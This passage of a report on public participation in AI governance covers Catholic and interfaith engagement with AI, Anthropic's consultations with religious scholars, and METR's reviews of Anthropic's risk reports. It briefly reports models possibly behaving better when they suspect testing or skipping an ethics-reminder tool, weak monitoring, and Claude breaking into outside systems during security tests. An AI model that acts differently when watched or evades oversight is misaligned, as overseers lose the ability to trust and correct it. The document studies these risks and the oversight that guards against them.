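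Evidence about Catholics is thinner. ACS Technologies, which sells church management software, surveyed 1,500 Americans in March 2026. According to Ignitum Today's *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views* (2026), the results suggest that many Catholics already shared Leo's view that AI should serve people and not replace them. Only about 315 respondents were Catholic. They answered before the encyclical appeared, so the survey can't show whether the pope changed anyone's mind.

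American Catholics don't automatically follow the pope on public questions. When Pew Research Center asked them in May and June 2026 about his approach to the Trump administration, 35 percent thought he was striking the right balance, 19 percent found him too critical and 16 percent not critical enough. The other 30 percent had no view or had never heard of him. A bishop can report what the Church teaches about AI, but he would need to ask his parishioners before claiming that they agree.

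### Preparing congregations

The Faraday Institute (2024), a research centre for science and religion, listed religious leaders' lack of knowledge among the main challenges for AI ethics in a handbook based on a 2023 conference on AI and faith. Two American organisations, AI and Faith and the Institute for Security and Technology, have tried to address this with *Religious Voices and Responsible AI*, which offers free courses for Christian and Muslim congregations. They published the courses in November 2026 after trials with partners including churches and mosques in California and Washington state.

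Each course has five units on how AI works and the ethical questions it raises, with a guide for a local facilitator who need not be clergy. The Christian units last one to two hours each and the Muslim units an hour and a half to two hours. Groups meet weekly or over a weekend. In the last unit, members decide how to apply what they have learned, then take the discussion to their households, local communities and policymakers.

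The organisers expect members to reach different conclusions and don't require a joint recommendation, so the course is closer to the learning phase of a citizens' assembly than to a full assembly. Members learn alongside people of the same faith, which may help them speak freely, but they hear less from people who would challenge their shared assumptions. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that opposes a race to build superhuman AI, funded the courses, so critics could fairly ask whether the material gives enough space to the view that the dangers are exaggerated.

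The organisers still need someone to listen to the graduates. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025) announced plans for an online hub that would list public comment periods and community consultations. A comment period would take members no higher than the consulted level. In *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (Vish and Khan, 2026), two of the project's staff, one Christian and one Muslim, found that Leo's call for "digital sobriety", or restraint in using technology, made sense in both their traditions. They also noted that a weakness is that it treats AI as a personal choice when much of the problem needs national and global policy.

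On September 16, 2026, the governing committee of the US Catholic bishops' conference unanimously approved a Task Force on Preserving Human Dignity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence, Angelus News reported. Its chair is Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose, whose diocese includes much of Silicon Valley. The committee met representatives of technology firms that day, and more than a dozen bishops then went to Congress to ask for safety rules and protection for children online. The task force has eight bishops and three lay consultants, according to Angelus News' *US bishops to discuss AI, migration and Church renewal at fall meeting*. The consultants are a theologian, a philosopher and the director of a university programme on Catholic social thought.

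In November, Cantú told the other bishops that the task force would help lobby lawmakers for "clear guardrails", monitor AI's effects on workers and speak up for them. It also hopes to collect and share good ways of teaching people about AI. At the same meeting, the bishops adopted investment guidelines that rule out companies whose AI fails to safeguard human dignity, according to WFTV's *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections*. Other Catholic institutions use these guidelines, so the guidelines could put financial pressure on developers, but much depends on who judges whether a company has failed.

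Cantú has acknowledged that the bishops "don't know much" about technology but says they are "learning quickly". The task force's plans mostly involve bishops speaking to lawmakers, investors and the faithful. By Leo's standard, parishioners should also be able to influence what the bishops say. The synod's listening sessions, which began in parishes, give the Church a recent model for this.

### Can religious reasons bind a plural public?

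Critics object that a law or a model's values apply to people of every faith and none, so imposing them is legitimate only for reasons that all these people could accept. In their view, reasons that depend on revelation don't qualify. The philosopher John Rawls, who gave this argument its best-known form, allowed citizens to offer religious reasons in public debate, provided that in due course they also offered reasons that don't depend on their religion.

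Many Americans share some of this unease. In an April 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,592 adults, 52 percent thought conservative Christians had gone too far in trying to push their religious values in government and public schools, while 48 percent thought non-religious liberals had gone too far in trying to keep religious values out, according to Christianity Daily's *Pew survey finds most Americans view religion as a positive force*. JNS's *U.S. adults likeliest since 2002 to say religion gaining influence in America* reports that most respondents wanted houses of worship to stay out of politics, although 55 percent had a positive view of religion's influence.

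Leo replies that the Church doesn't seek to bind the public. He writes that it does not claim to take over the functions of the state or hold a monopoly on truth, and that it speaks to promote communion, not to dominate. This answers the objection as long as religious communities advise and elected bodies decide, but it would not if a developer trained a model on one church's teaching and released it to everyone.

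The objection also applies to developers. A model's values always come from somewhere, and Al Marzouqi and Shields argue in *The AI Wisdom Gap* that the real question is who determines them and which moral traditions they reflect. Both represent an interfaith alliance that wants religious leaders to have a larger role, but their point doesn't depend on religion. An atheist could also object that a few employees in San Francisco chose the morals of a system she has to deal with at work.

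Much of what Leo wants can also be defended without his theology. Landemore defends inclusion because it improves decisions, Hansson because people have a claim against unfair risks, and neither appeals to God. Other parts of the encyclical are harder to separate from his theology, such as the claim that a city must first build on a firm relationship with God. A legislature can accept the call for participation without accepting that claim.

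The philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff thinks Rawls's rule treats believers unfairly, because it asks them to set aside their deepest reasons while secular citizens can argue from theirs. Jürgen Habermas proposed a compromise in which people may speak in religious terms in public debate, but parliaments, courts and officials must justify their decisions in terms open to everyone. He also asked secular citizens to help translate religious arguments into those terms. On an AI assembly, a Muslim member could then say that her faith leads her to oppose a chatbot that imitates the dead, and an atheist member would help her look for a reason he could also accept. If they found one, her objection could go into the recommendations with that reason.

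## What happens when AI companies consult religious leaders?

AI companies were already seeking advice from religious thinkers when Leo published his encyclical in May 2026, and Anthropic did the most. In the autumn of 2025 Christopher Olah, a co-founder who leads the company's research into what happens inside its models, began contacting scholars of different faiths. *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (Indian Express, 2026) reprints a *New York Times* investigation of the private meetings and calls. The reporter interviewed Olah and 20 of the religious and philosophical thinkers involved. She found that Anthropic held the talks to learn how old moral traditions might help train Claude to behave well, and to raise the possibility that AI systems are conscious.

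### Anthropic's meetings

The best-documented meeting took place at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the afternoon of March 30, 2026, and all of the next day. About 15 Catholics and Protestants from churches, universities and business attended. Greg Cootsona, a Presbyterian minister who directs AI and Faith, was invited by email. Brian Patrick Green, who teaches technology ethics at Santa Clara University, was invited through a friend of a friend after Anthropic asked for names, according to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*.

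According to a *Washington Post* report based on four participants' accounts and reprinted by Beliefnet (2026), the questions included how Claude should respond to someone who is grieving or at risk of self-harm, what attitude it should take to being shut off, and whether it could be a "child of God". The guests spent most of their time with Olah's team. Some company staff did not want to rule out that they were creating something they owed moral duties to, while others found that idea unhelpful.

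In AI and Faith's *Near the Room Where it Happens*, Cootsona describes a discussion of self-harm in which Anthropic's staff told the group about two suggestions made on another occasion. A Catholic thought Claude could remind a despairing person that they are a child of God, made in God's image, and can find a way back through repentance. A Buddhist thinker traced the despair to attachment and cited the teaching that people have no soul. Someone proposed training Claude to integrate both views, and Cootsona wondered how anyone could do that.

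In April, Anthropic invited people from a wider range of traditions, including Jews, Hindus, Sikhs, Latter-day Saints and Greek Orthodox Christians. Jenna Nicholas, a venture capitalist and member of the Baha'i community, wrote in Religion News Service's *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering* (2026) that investors also attended, and that a main question was how to train Claude to reduce loneliness instead of deepening it. Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi from Israel and former computer engineer, gave the company a 35-page critique of Claude's constitution. According to The Indian Express's *Why Anthropic is turning to religion to shape Claude's values*, he argued that no list of rules is enough, so Claude would need to exercise moral judgement within a framework of values, and he asked whose values those would be.

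In *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 19, 2026), Anthropic said it had talked with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which it did not name. The company said it wanted to learn how good character forms and was not trying to align Claude with any one tradition. It hoped the talks "might inform" the constitution, the values it trains into Claude and the behaviour it tests for, but listed no change to any of them. By September it had added psychologists and civic figures to the meetings and was preparing an updated constitution, according to El Observador's *Anthropic reúne en secreto a rabinos, curas y teólogos*, which summarises the *Times* investigation.

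### The ethical reminder

The May account describes one experiment, which grew out of a session with scholars who study both neuroscience and the formation of character. Its origins are therefore at least as scientific as religious. The group kept returning to the role other people play in moral development. A mentor can act as an external conscience, someone to turn to under pressure to act against one's own values. Anthropic's researchers wondered whether something similar might help a model.

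Researchers gave Claude a tool, a function it could call while working on a task, that returned a brief reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude called it just before consequential actions and often noted its own conflict of interest. When they built the tool into Claude's decision loop, the cycle in which an AI agent chooses each next step, they found "markedly lower rates of misaligned behavior" on several internal tests.

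Anthropic gave no rates and named neither the tests nor the model, so outsiders cannot judge the size of the effect. It also said it was still working out how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to reflect. A third version of the experiment could separate the two by using a tool that interrupts Claude in the same way but returns a neutral sentence. Suppose Claude misbehaved in 10 percent of cases with no tool, 6 percent with the neutral one and 5 percent with the ethical one. Then the pause would account for four of the five points of improvement, and the content of the reminder for one.

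Even a large effect from the content would need careful interpretation, because a model that receives a message about ethics in the middle of a task may infer that someone is testing it and behave better only for that reason. If the model decides when to call the tool, the tool could also fail when it matters most, since a model intent on misbehaving could avoid calling it.

### Olah's speech at the Vatican

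On May 25, Olah spoke at the presentation of the encyclical in Rome, and Anthropic published the text as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026). He began by acknowledging that every frontier laboratory, including his own, works under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. These include the need to stay commercially viable and keep up with research, geopolitical pressure, and the pride and ambition of the laboratory's own people, and they influence even those who sincerely want to do good. He argued that it is therefore enormously important for people outside those incentives to pay close attention and say hard things.

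Olah also rejected the idea that computer scientists are the best people to handle AI. In his view, mathematics and programming make a model possible, but choosing its character is more clearly a matter for the humanities, religion, philosophy and society at large. He wanted the Church's help with the global poor, who may not share in the gains from AI; with what it would mean for people to flourish alongside AI; and with the nature of the models themselves.

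Wagman (2026) set the speech beside Amodei's remark that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", and asked what the Vatican and Silicon Valley knew that governments didn't. Companies rarely make this case against themselves. Olah asked for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing", but did not propose that anyone should be able to stop the labs. The case supports more than he asked for. If incentives distort a laboratory's decisions, they will also distort its judgement about which criticisms to accept, and outsiders who can only speak leave that judgement to the laboratory.

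Olah's third topic put him at odds with his host. He told the audience that his team finds internal states that functionally mirror joy, fear and grief, and that he didn't know what this meant. Leo's encyclical states that AI systems do not feel joy or pain. Olah had seen an advance copy some days before the event and proposed withdrawing. The Catholic commentator Hale (2026) recounts that, according to two participants who spoke to the *Times*, Olah and his team then privately lobbied the pope's advisers to take machine consciousness seriously. Hale treats this as an attempt to edit papal teaching, though asking advisers to keep an open mind is milder than that. On this point, Leo was the kind of moral voice Olah's speech had called for, one that the incentives cannot bend. He kept his position and still thanked Olah by name at the launch.

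### The Faith-AI Covenant

Anthropic chose the guests and the agenda for its own meetings. The Faith-AI Covenant, a series of roundtables that began in 2026, has an outside convener, the Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities. The alliance is based in Geneva and works against extremism and human trafficking. Its partner is Precognition, headed by Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who became a British government minister. Shields told the Associated Press that she wanted companies eventually to abide by a "set of norms or principles".

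| Roundtable | Who came | What they discussed |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 30 April 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic; Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu, Sikh, Buddhist and Baha'i organisations; civil society groups | AI's impact on human life; the shared duties of builders and institutions |
| Paris, 26 June 2026 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services; faith leaders, policymakers and academics from across Europe | People who turn to AI for guidance; trust and resilience |
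| Nairobi, 13 October 2026 | Christian, Muslim and interfaith networks; African technology organisations; academics and civil society experts | Radicalisation of young people; children's emotional wellbeing |

The New York discussion took place behind closed doors, though the organisers listed the participating organisations in a press release (Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, 2026). In Paris, Anthropic led a session on advanced AI systems before the working sessions began, according to the organisers' *Faith-AI Covenant Paris Roundtable Explores Human Dignity, Trust and Resilience* (2026).

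Participants at the Nairobi meeting raised problems that don't appear in the San Francisco accounts. They discussed software that can translate extremist recruitment material into Swahili and Somali. A supportive opinion article in The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, warned that a young person who asks about their faith in an African language may get a less accurate answer with no sign that it is worse. It also warned that training data rarely covers African traditional religions adequately. Clergy can help by telling developers when an answer about their own religion is wrong.

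In May the organisers planned to visit Beijing, Bengaluru, Nairobi, Paris and Singapore during 2026, with Abu Dhabi last. By mid-October they had held three roundtables and moved the final one to 2027, though they still expected to meet in Asia before the end of the year. According to WAM (2026), the state news agency of the United Arab Emirates, the Covenant will consist of principles and voluntary commitments. The organisers credit the Emirates' model of combining investment in AI with interfaith dialogue, and Shields said the purpose was "not to slow innovation". That makes it easier for companies to attend, but it also means the Covenant will offer little to people who want development to slow down.

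### Religion as a rule book

Anthropologist Webb Keane of the University of Michigan objects to the idea of religion behind such consultations. He told the Associated Press that people commonly think of religion as a rule book. That picture comes from scripture-centred religions, in practice Judaism, Christianity and Islam. A company that assumes every religion contains moral principles it can extract will favour the traditions that best fit this assumption and distort the others, particularly those that don't see themselves mainly as systems of ethics. This approach leaves out doctrine, ritual and relationships, according to Business Standard's *To make artificial intelligence morally good, tech cos turn to religion*.

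Cootsona's example of the despairing user shows the difficulty. The Catholic's advice depends on the belief that God made this person, while the Buddhist's depends on the belief that there is no permanent self to condemn. A chatbot that blended the two would offer comfort that neither adviser could endorse. Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who sits on Meta's Oversight Board, told the same reporter that living traditions absorb ideas from each other organically, whereas AI often "just throws it all together". A chatbot could avoid some of this by asking what a person believes and then drawing on that tradition, but it would still need a way to answer people who don't say.

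The objection applies most directly to OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect something like a weighted average of humanity's moral view. Anthropic has a partial defence, because it asked how character forms, and many traditions answer with practices and relationships instead of rules. But the reminder tool loses much of what a mentor offers. A mentor is another person, who may notice something the learner has missed or think the learner's principles are wrong, while the tool repeats Claude's own commitments, which Anthropic wrote.

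### Allies, sincerity and distraction

Green told the *Post* that some of the Christians invited in March at first wondered whether Anthropic was looking for political allies. The company was then in conflict with the Pentagon over the use of its models in weapons, and allies of President Trump had accused it of lobbying for excessive regulation. All four participants who spoke to the *Post* concluded that the staff really wanted help. Green said that the company had blind spots and that "that's exactly why they want us there". Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, compared Anthropic's culture to that of a good college campus and said the meetings were more rigorous than her conversations with other technology companies.

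These accounts deserve some weight, since several came from people who study technology ethics professionally and would be embarrassed to be taken in. But Anthropic selected them and hosted them generously. One April dinner was at an expensive tasting-menu restaurant, and participants took home a handwritten note and a bound copy of Claude's constitution. In a post that Hale quotes, the theologian David Decosimo criticised the company for courting religious leaders under nondisclosure agreements "all while wining & dining them to the max".

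Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told Scientific American that it may make more sense to judge companies by what they do than by whether they are sincere, and to note the incentives their business model creates. Olah made a similar point when he said that good intentions don't protect a laboratory from its incentives. By that standard, the public evidence is limited to one experiment, reported in a paragraph, and a constitution still under revision. Green said that everybody listened in his meeting, but that there was also a question of what to do with the information afterwards.

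Another criticism is that the talks draw attention away from more important matters. Rumman Chowdhury, US science envoy for AI under President Biden, called them a distraction at best. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected that they start from the assumption that companies will build these systems and cover only how to make the result good. Petit and Oleart made the same complaint about the question put to Belgium's citizen panel. Shields gave the critics some support when she argued that "regulation can't keep up with this" and offered faith leaders' moral expertise in response.

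Some religious leaders have kept speaking about regulation after meeting the companies, which weakens the charge of distraction. The US Catholic bishops met technology firms in September and then asked Congress for safety rules on the same day. Leo shared a stage with Olah and called for AI to be "disarmed". Baker's criticism is harder to answer, because the questions Anthropic reported asking were about how to form Claude's character. However, the company said in May that later conversations would turn to work, institutions and the distribution of power.

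### Whom did the guests represent?

Many of the people Anthropic invited to these meetings were scholars who already worked on AI, though news reports often describe the meetings as consultations with religious leaders. Green directs a university programme in technology ethics, Sullivan leads an initiative on ethics and AI, and Navon wrote his dissertation on the ethics of machine consciousness. Such people can understand a technical briefing and give useful advice within two days. They resemble an expert panel more than a congregation, and none of them described being sent by a congregation.

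Olah first approached Charles Camosy, a Catholic bioethicist known for his work on the moral standing of animals, because he expected Camosy to be open-minded about AI consciousness. Choosing someone for that reason is an understandable way to start an awkward conversation, but a poor way to find out what Catholics think.

The New York roundtable came closer to representation because it included delegates from the Sikh Coalition, the New York Board of Rabbis and the Hindu Temple Society of North America, who can report back to their organisations' members or congregations. Clergy also bring useful experience. A priest who has sat with hundreds of bereaved families knows a good deal about what helps them, which is valuable to a company whose chatbot talks to bereaved people. But he would have to ask his parishioners to know whether they want that chatbot to exist. The many people who belong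 to no religion need someone else to speak for them, though Anthropic says it has also consulted humanists.

Confidentiality made it harder for participants to report back. Many signed agreements not to reveal Anthropic's unpublished research, and the company asked that key parts of many conversations stay private. Cootsona's meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which allows people to repeat what was said without identifying who was there. A laboratory has good reasons to protect unpublished research, and the agreements did not stop Navon from criticising Anthropic in public. But communities can't check conclusions based on evidence that participants must keep confidential.

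This matters especially for AI consciousness, because information on that subject flowed mostly from the company to its guests. Sullivan described a meeting in which staff explained their models and the faith leaders responded. An assembly organiser would also have invited a scientist who doubts that the methods of Olah's team can show anything about feelings. Many of those the *Times* interviewed arrived sceptical and left ready to take the question seriously, and at least a few left as converts. Camosy denies that anyone steered him, and concluded on reflection that current models have no significant moral status. An Anthropic spokeswoman said that Claude's suffering was not the main topic of the meetings.

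### Advice on character and power over decisions

Claude's character influences what millions of people hear about grief, medicine and politics, and it can affect what customers are able to do with the product. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, complained in March that Anthropic's policy preferences were "baked into the model through its constitution". Anyone who changed the constitution would therefore have influence well beyond the chatbot's tone.

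The guests could only offer advice, which Anthropic could use or ignore without promising to respond. This places them at the consulted level, alongside the people who comment on OpenAI's Model Spec. Their advice mostly concerned the model's values. Cootsona's account also mentions some economic questions, but participants have not reported being asked whether Anthropic should release a particular model, how much risk it may impose or how fast it should go. Somebody at Anthropic does approve each release, even though, as Cootsona wrote, there is "no single room" where people make decisions about AI.

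Navon's exchange with the staff shows what happened when advice concerned the business itself. He argued that if Claude might be conscious, the company was making a slave of it. By his account, the staff acknowledged the problem but replied that all the laboratories were doing it and that Anthropic was at least being nice to its models. "So you are nice slave owners," he answered. The staff's reply is a problem even if Claude is not conscious, because they justified continuing by pointing to their competitors. A month later, Olah told the Vatican that laboratories needed outside critics because of such pressures.

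## Who stands between developers and the public, and what do they do?

Intermediaries between developers and the public can do five jobs: explain technical claims to the public, carry people's experience and objections back to developers, convene the two sides, vouch for or dispute what developers say, and press developers for an answer. Olah wanted outsiders who would tell the laboratories when they were failing, which is only part of this work.

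### The five jobs

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its models. The next day, a blog post for cybersecurity professionals, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), listed the main changes since the previous edition. Few people outside the field will read a report that long, so whoever summarises it decides what everyone else learns. Journalists do most of the explaining, while scientific panels do it more slowly and mainly for governments. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises research and deliberately makes no policy recommendations.

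Unions are well placed to tell developers about people's experience of AI, because their members work with it. In December 2023 the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, agreed with Microsoft that workers' views would inform the company's development of AI. Developers' own public-engagement staff also relay what the public tells them. In 2025, OpenAI's staff turned participants' rankings into proposed changes to the Model Spec. Such staff know whom to tell inside the company, but the company pays them, which makes it harder to insist on an objection their managers dislike.

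DemocracyNext, Connected by Data and the Interfaith Alliance act as conveners. Outside evaluators vouch for or dispute what developers say. The best known is METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what frontier models can do and reviews developers' safety claims.

Campaigners press developers for answers. In the autumn of 2026 Nathan Calvin, who works on AI safety policy, published nine complaints about Anthropic, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length. As Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei dismissed four of the complaints as ordinary business, defended the company on two and conceded that it could have handled the other three better. He also wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism almost daily. But he could have ignored Calvin with few consequences. Unions have more leverage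 because their members can stop work. After a strike of nearly five months in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that requires film studios to tell writers when material given to them is AI-generated.

| Intermediary | Jobs it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | Explaining, pressing | Seldom carry ordinary people's views to developers |
| Outside evaluators | Vouching and disputing | Need the developer's permission to look |
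| Scientific panels | Explaining | Slow, and written for officials |
| Civil-society groups | Convening, pressing | Few of the people they speak for chose them |
| Unions | Carrying back, pressing | Speak for members, while many workers have no union |
| Clergy | Explaining, carrying back | Often know little about AI |
| Developers' engagement staff | Carrying back, convening | Work for the developer |

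Some of the jobs conflict. An evaluator that campaigned for a halt to AI development would give companies a reason to withdraw its access, and a convener that attacked one side would soon be unable to bring the sides together. A single body that tried to do all five jobs would probably do several of them badly.

### What makes a good go-between

The political scientist David Guston coined the term "boundary organisation" for a body that works between science and politics, involves people from both, and answers separately to each. One example is the Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980 to study air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry each pay about half of its core budget, so neither can easily dismiss its findings as the other's propaganda. In the 1990s industry groups attacked two studies that linked fine particles in the air to early death, and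 demanded the raw data, which included confidential health records. The institute arranged for independent analysts to reanalyse the data, and in 2000 it published their results, which largely confirmed the original findings. Most people had to take this on trust, but the critics themselves helped to fund the institute.

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke Jr., another political scientist, distinguishes advocates, who try to narrow a choice to one option, from honest brokers, who lay out the range of options and what each would involve. For a new model, an advocate might argue for delay, while a broker would compare delay with full release and with release to a few vetted customers. Pielke accepts that democracies need advocates, but he objects to experts who present their own preference as if the science required it. Even an evaluator who calls a risk "low" is partly making a value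 judgement. Pielke thinks a committee with mixed views is more likely to broker honestly than any single expert.

A go-between also has to understand both developers and the public, who use the same AI terms differently. Nerlich (2025), in *Public engagement with AI*, points out that lay people tend to take "AI alignment" to mean making AI good or safe in general, while researchers often mean something much narrower, such as preventing a model from finding ways to score well without doing the task. She wonders who can talk to both groups in their own terms.

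The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it fluently with specialists. Collins had spent years among physicists who search for gravitational waves, but he could not have done their research. In a test published in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same technical questions, and nine other physicists in the field tried to identify the physicist from the answers. Seven couldn't tell, and two chose Collins.

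According to Steven Epstein's history *Impure Science* (1996), AIDS activists in the late 1980s learned the vocabulary of clinical trials well enough to argue with researchers about who could enrol and what other drugs patients could take. They won seats on the committees that planned the trials. Their case suggests that an outsider's objection has more effect when someone can restate it in the specialists' terms.

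People acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time with specialists, and they often become friends with those specialists in the same way. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. It would be hard to find an intermediary who understands frontier AI thoroughly and has no such ties.

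### METR reviews a risk report

In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. The contents pages of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list the company's argument as eight numbered claims. Anthropic argued that its models probably could not do much serious harm in secret, that the misbehaviour it knew about would cause little damage, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably contain much of what remained. It also listed ways it could be wrong, such as that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

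Anthropic wrote a complete version of its Risk Report for internal use and published one with passages removed. METR read the internal version and gave its conclusions on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk from its models as of July 2026. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or training. A rating based on limited capabilities no longer holds once a stronger model arrives, whereas good safeguards might keep working for a while.

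Jurkovic and colleagues also found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The main benefit of a reviewer with privileged access is that they can reach conclusions like this one, which a member of the public could not have reached from the published report.

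The reviewers could not show readers the examples. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on the internal report, so they had no independent way to notice if that report left something out. Anthropic could also veto publication or redact any part. METR stated that Anthropic made no redactions and that no conclusion changed before publication. That is reassuring about this review, but readers can't tell from it whether Anthropic has ever vetoed another. If a company commissioned ten reviews under these terms and blocked the three harshest, the public would see only the other seven, and the reviewers who wrote them could truthfully state that the company had redacted nothing.

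| What METR told the public | What a lay reader must take on trust |
|---|---|
| It read Anthropic's internal report | That the internal report was complete and accurate |
| Anthropic redacted nothing in the review | That no harsher review went unpublished |
| Withheld examples made the monitoring look weaker | That METR interpreted the examples correctly |
| The risk was probably low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities | That METR can measure those capabilities, and that "low" means roughly what the reader thinks |

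METR has before now agreed with Anthropic's conclusion while rejecting its evidence. In its review of another section of the previous risk report, published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the low-risk rating if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the rating because of its own later tests and because nobody had reported the model automating research in a key field. A headline saying that METR confirmed the low risk would be correct but would omit most of METR's findings.

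The reviewers did the vouching and disputing, and bloggers and reporters explained the result. Nobody in this case conveyed the public's views to Anthropic or brought the two together, so the people who would bear a "low" risk of catastrophe were never asked whether it was acceptable.

### More access, more secrecy

Five days before the October review appeared, Anthropic changed the terms for future ones. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish information that would help malicious users or competitors, so it lets evaluators see that information and publish their reasoned conclusions. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They had no access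 to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto the embedded employees' findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted content.

Some other evaluators have weaker publication rights. SecureBio, which reviewed Anthropic's claims about biological and chemical weapons, needed the company's approval to publish. When a review is called independent, it therefore helps to know who could have blocked its publication.

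A developer can discover problems while preparing evidence for an outsider. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that while staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR, they discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case.

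METR had deeper access in a separate project that Anthropic had arranged earlier in the year. For about 11 weeks, its evaluators studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

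*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic's public and private reports differed. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence may have been accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was.

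This time Anthropic redacted much more. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the redactions limited how far METR could share its detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He has a point, although the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, as he acknowledged. Compared with the October reviewers, who published everything they wrote, the November reviewers saw much more but had to withhold much of it.

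Cotra (2026), who helped produce a METR report, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She thinks outside scientists must trust that evaluators aren't lying, but shouldn't have to trust their judgement on hard questions. Without the evidence, outsiders can't tell a careful evaluator from a lazy one. Most lay readers can't assess the evidence themselves, but they still benefit if it is public, because they can see whether scientists with no connection to METR or the company dispute the conclusion.

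### Messengers people already trust

Even a fully transparent review would reach few people, and some would reject it because of its source. In September 2026 the conservative outlet Blaze Media told readers that METR's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good for the world as a whole, meant METR did not share their values (*Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies*, 2026). Many of those readers would give more weight to a pastor, a doctor or a neighbour.

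Hokmah, a project its founder was still building in 2026, would train trusted local messengers in faith and working-class communities in the United States. The founder spent twenty years in community organising before moving into AI safety. She argues that disclosure laws depend on an untested assumption, that telling people a text or video is AI-made protects them from its influence. Hokmah would study whether people who understand what they are dealing with are better protected. It would then seek a law requiring evidence that people understand an AI system before it engages faith communities and vulnerable groups on a large scale.

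The question is good and testable, but Hokmah has no results yet. The proposed law would also need someone to certify that a community understands. If the messengers did this, they would gain considerable power over what reaches their neighbours.

An older project has at least shown that some Christians want to discuss AI. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University and colleagues wrote discussion guides for them, with one-page introductions that a church could use without an expert present. In an interview for *Profiles in Science Engagement with Faith Communities*, he says that he spoke at Sunday schools that had contacted him and that people used the guides on at least three continents. The team set no targets for influence, so nobody knows whether the guides changed anyone's understanding.

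The best evidence that trusted messengers work comes from health. Ronald Victor and colleagues (2018) ran a trial in 52 Black-owned barbershops in the Los Angeles area, with 319 Black men who had high blood pressure. In some shops, barbers encouraged customers to meet a pharmacist who came to the shop and prescribed medicine. In the others, barbers encouraged healthier habits and a visit to the doctor. After six months, systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) had fallen by 27 points in the first group and 9 in the second.

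Barbers encouraged their customers in both groups, so the difference came from the pharmacist, although the barbershop made the pharmacist easy to reach and to trust. For AI, this suggests that a pastor who explains a risk report will achieve less than one who can also introduce his congregation to somebody able to act on their objections. No such person is available for most decisions about frontier models.

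Trusted messengers have had mixed results on climate change. Matthew Goldberg and colleagues (2021) showed online videos by conservative speakers to voters in two US congressional districts for a month, and Republicans' understanding that climate change is real, harmful and caused by humans rose by several percentage points. Nan Li and colleagues (2016) surveyed Americans before and after Pope Francis released his 2015 encyclical on the environment and found no general rise in concern. Conservative Catholics who knew about the encyclical tended to lower their opinion of his credibility on climate change, so people can lose trust in a messenger whose message conflicts with a stronger loyalty. AI does not yet divide Americans by party as sharply as climate change does, so messengers may have an easier task now than in a few years.

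### Dependence and distortion

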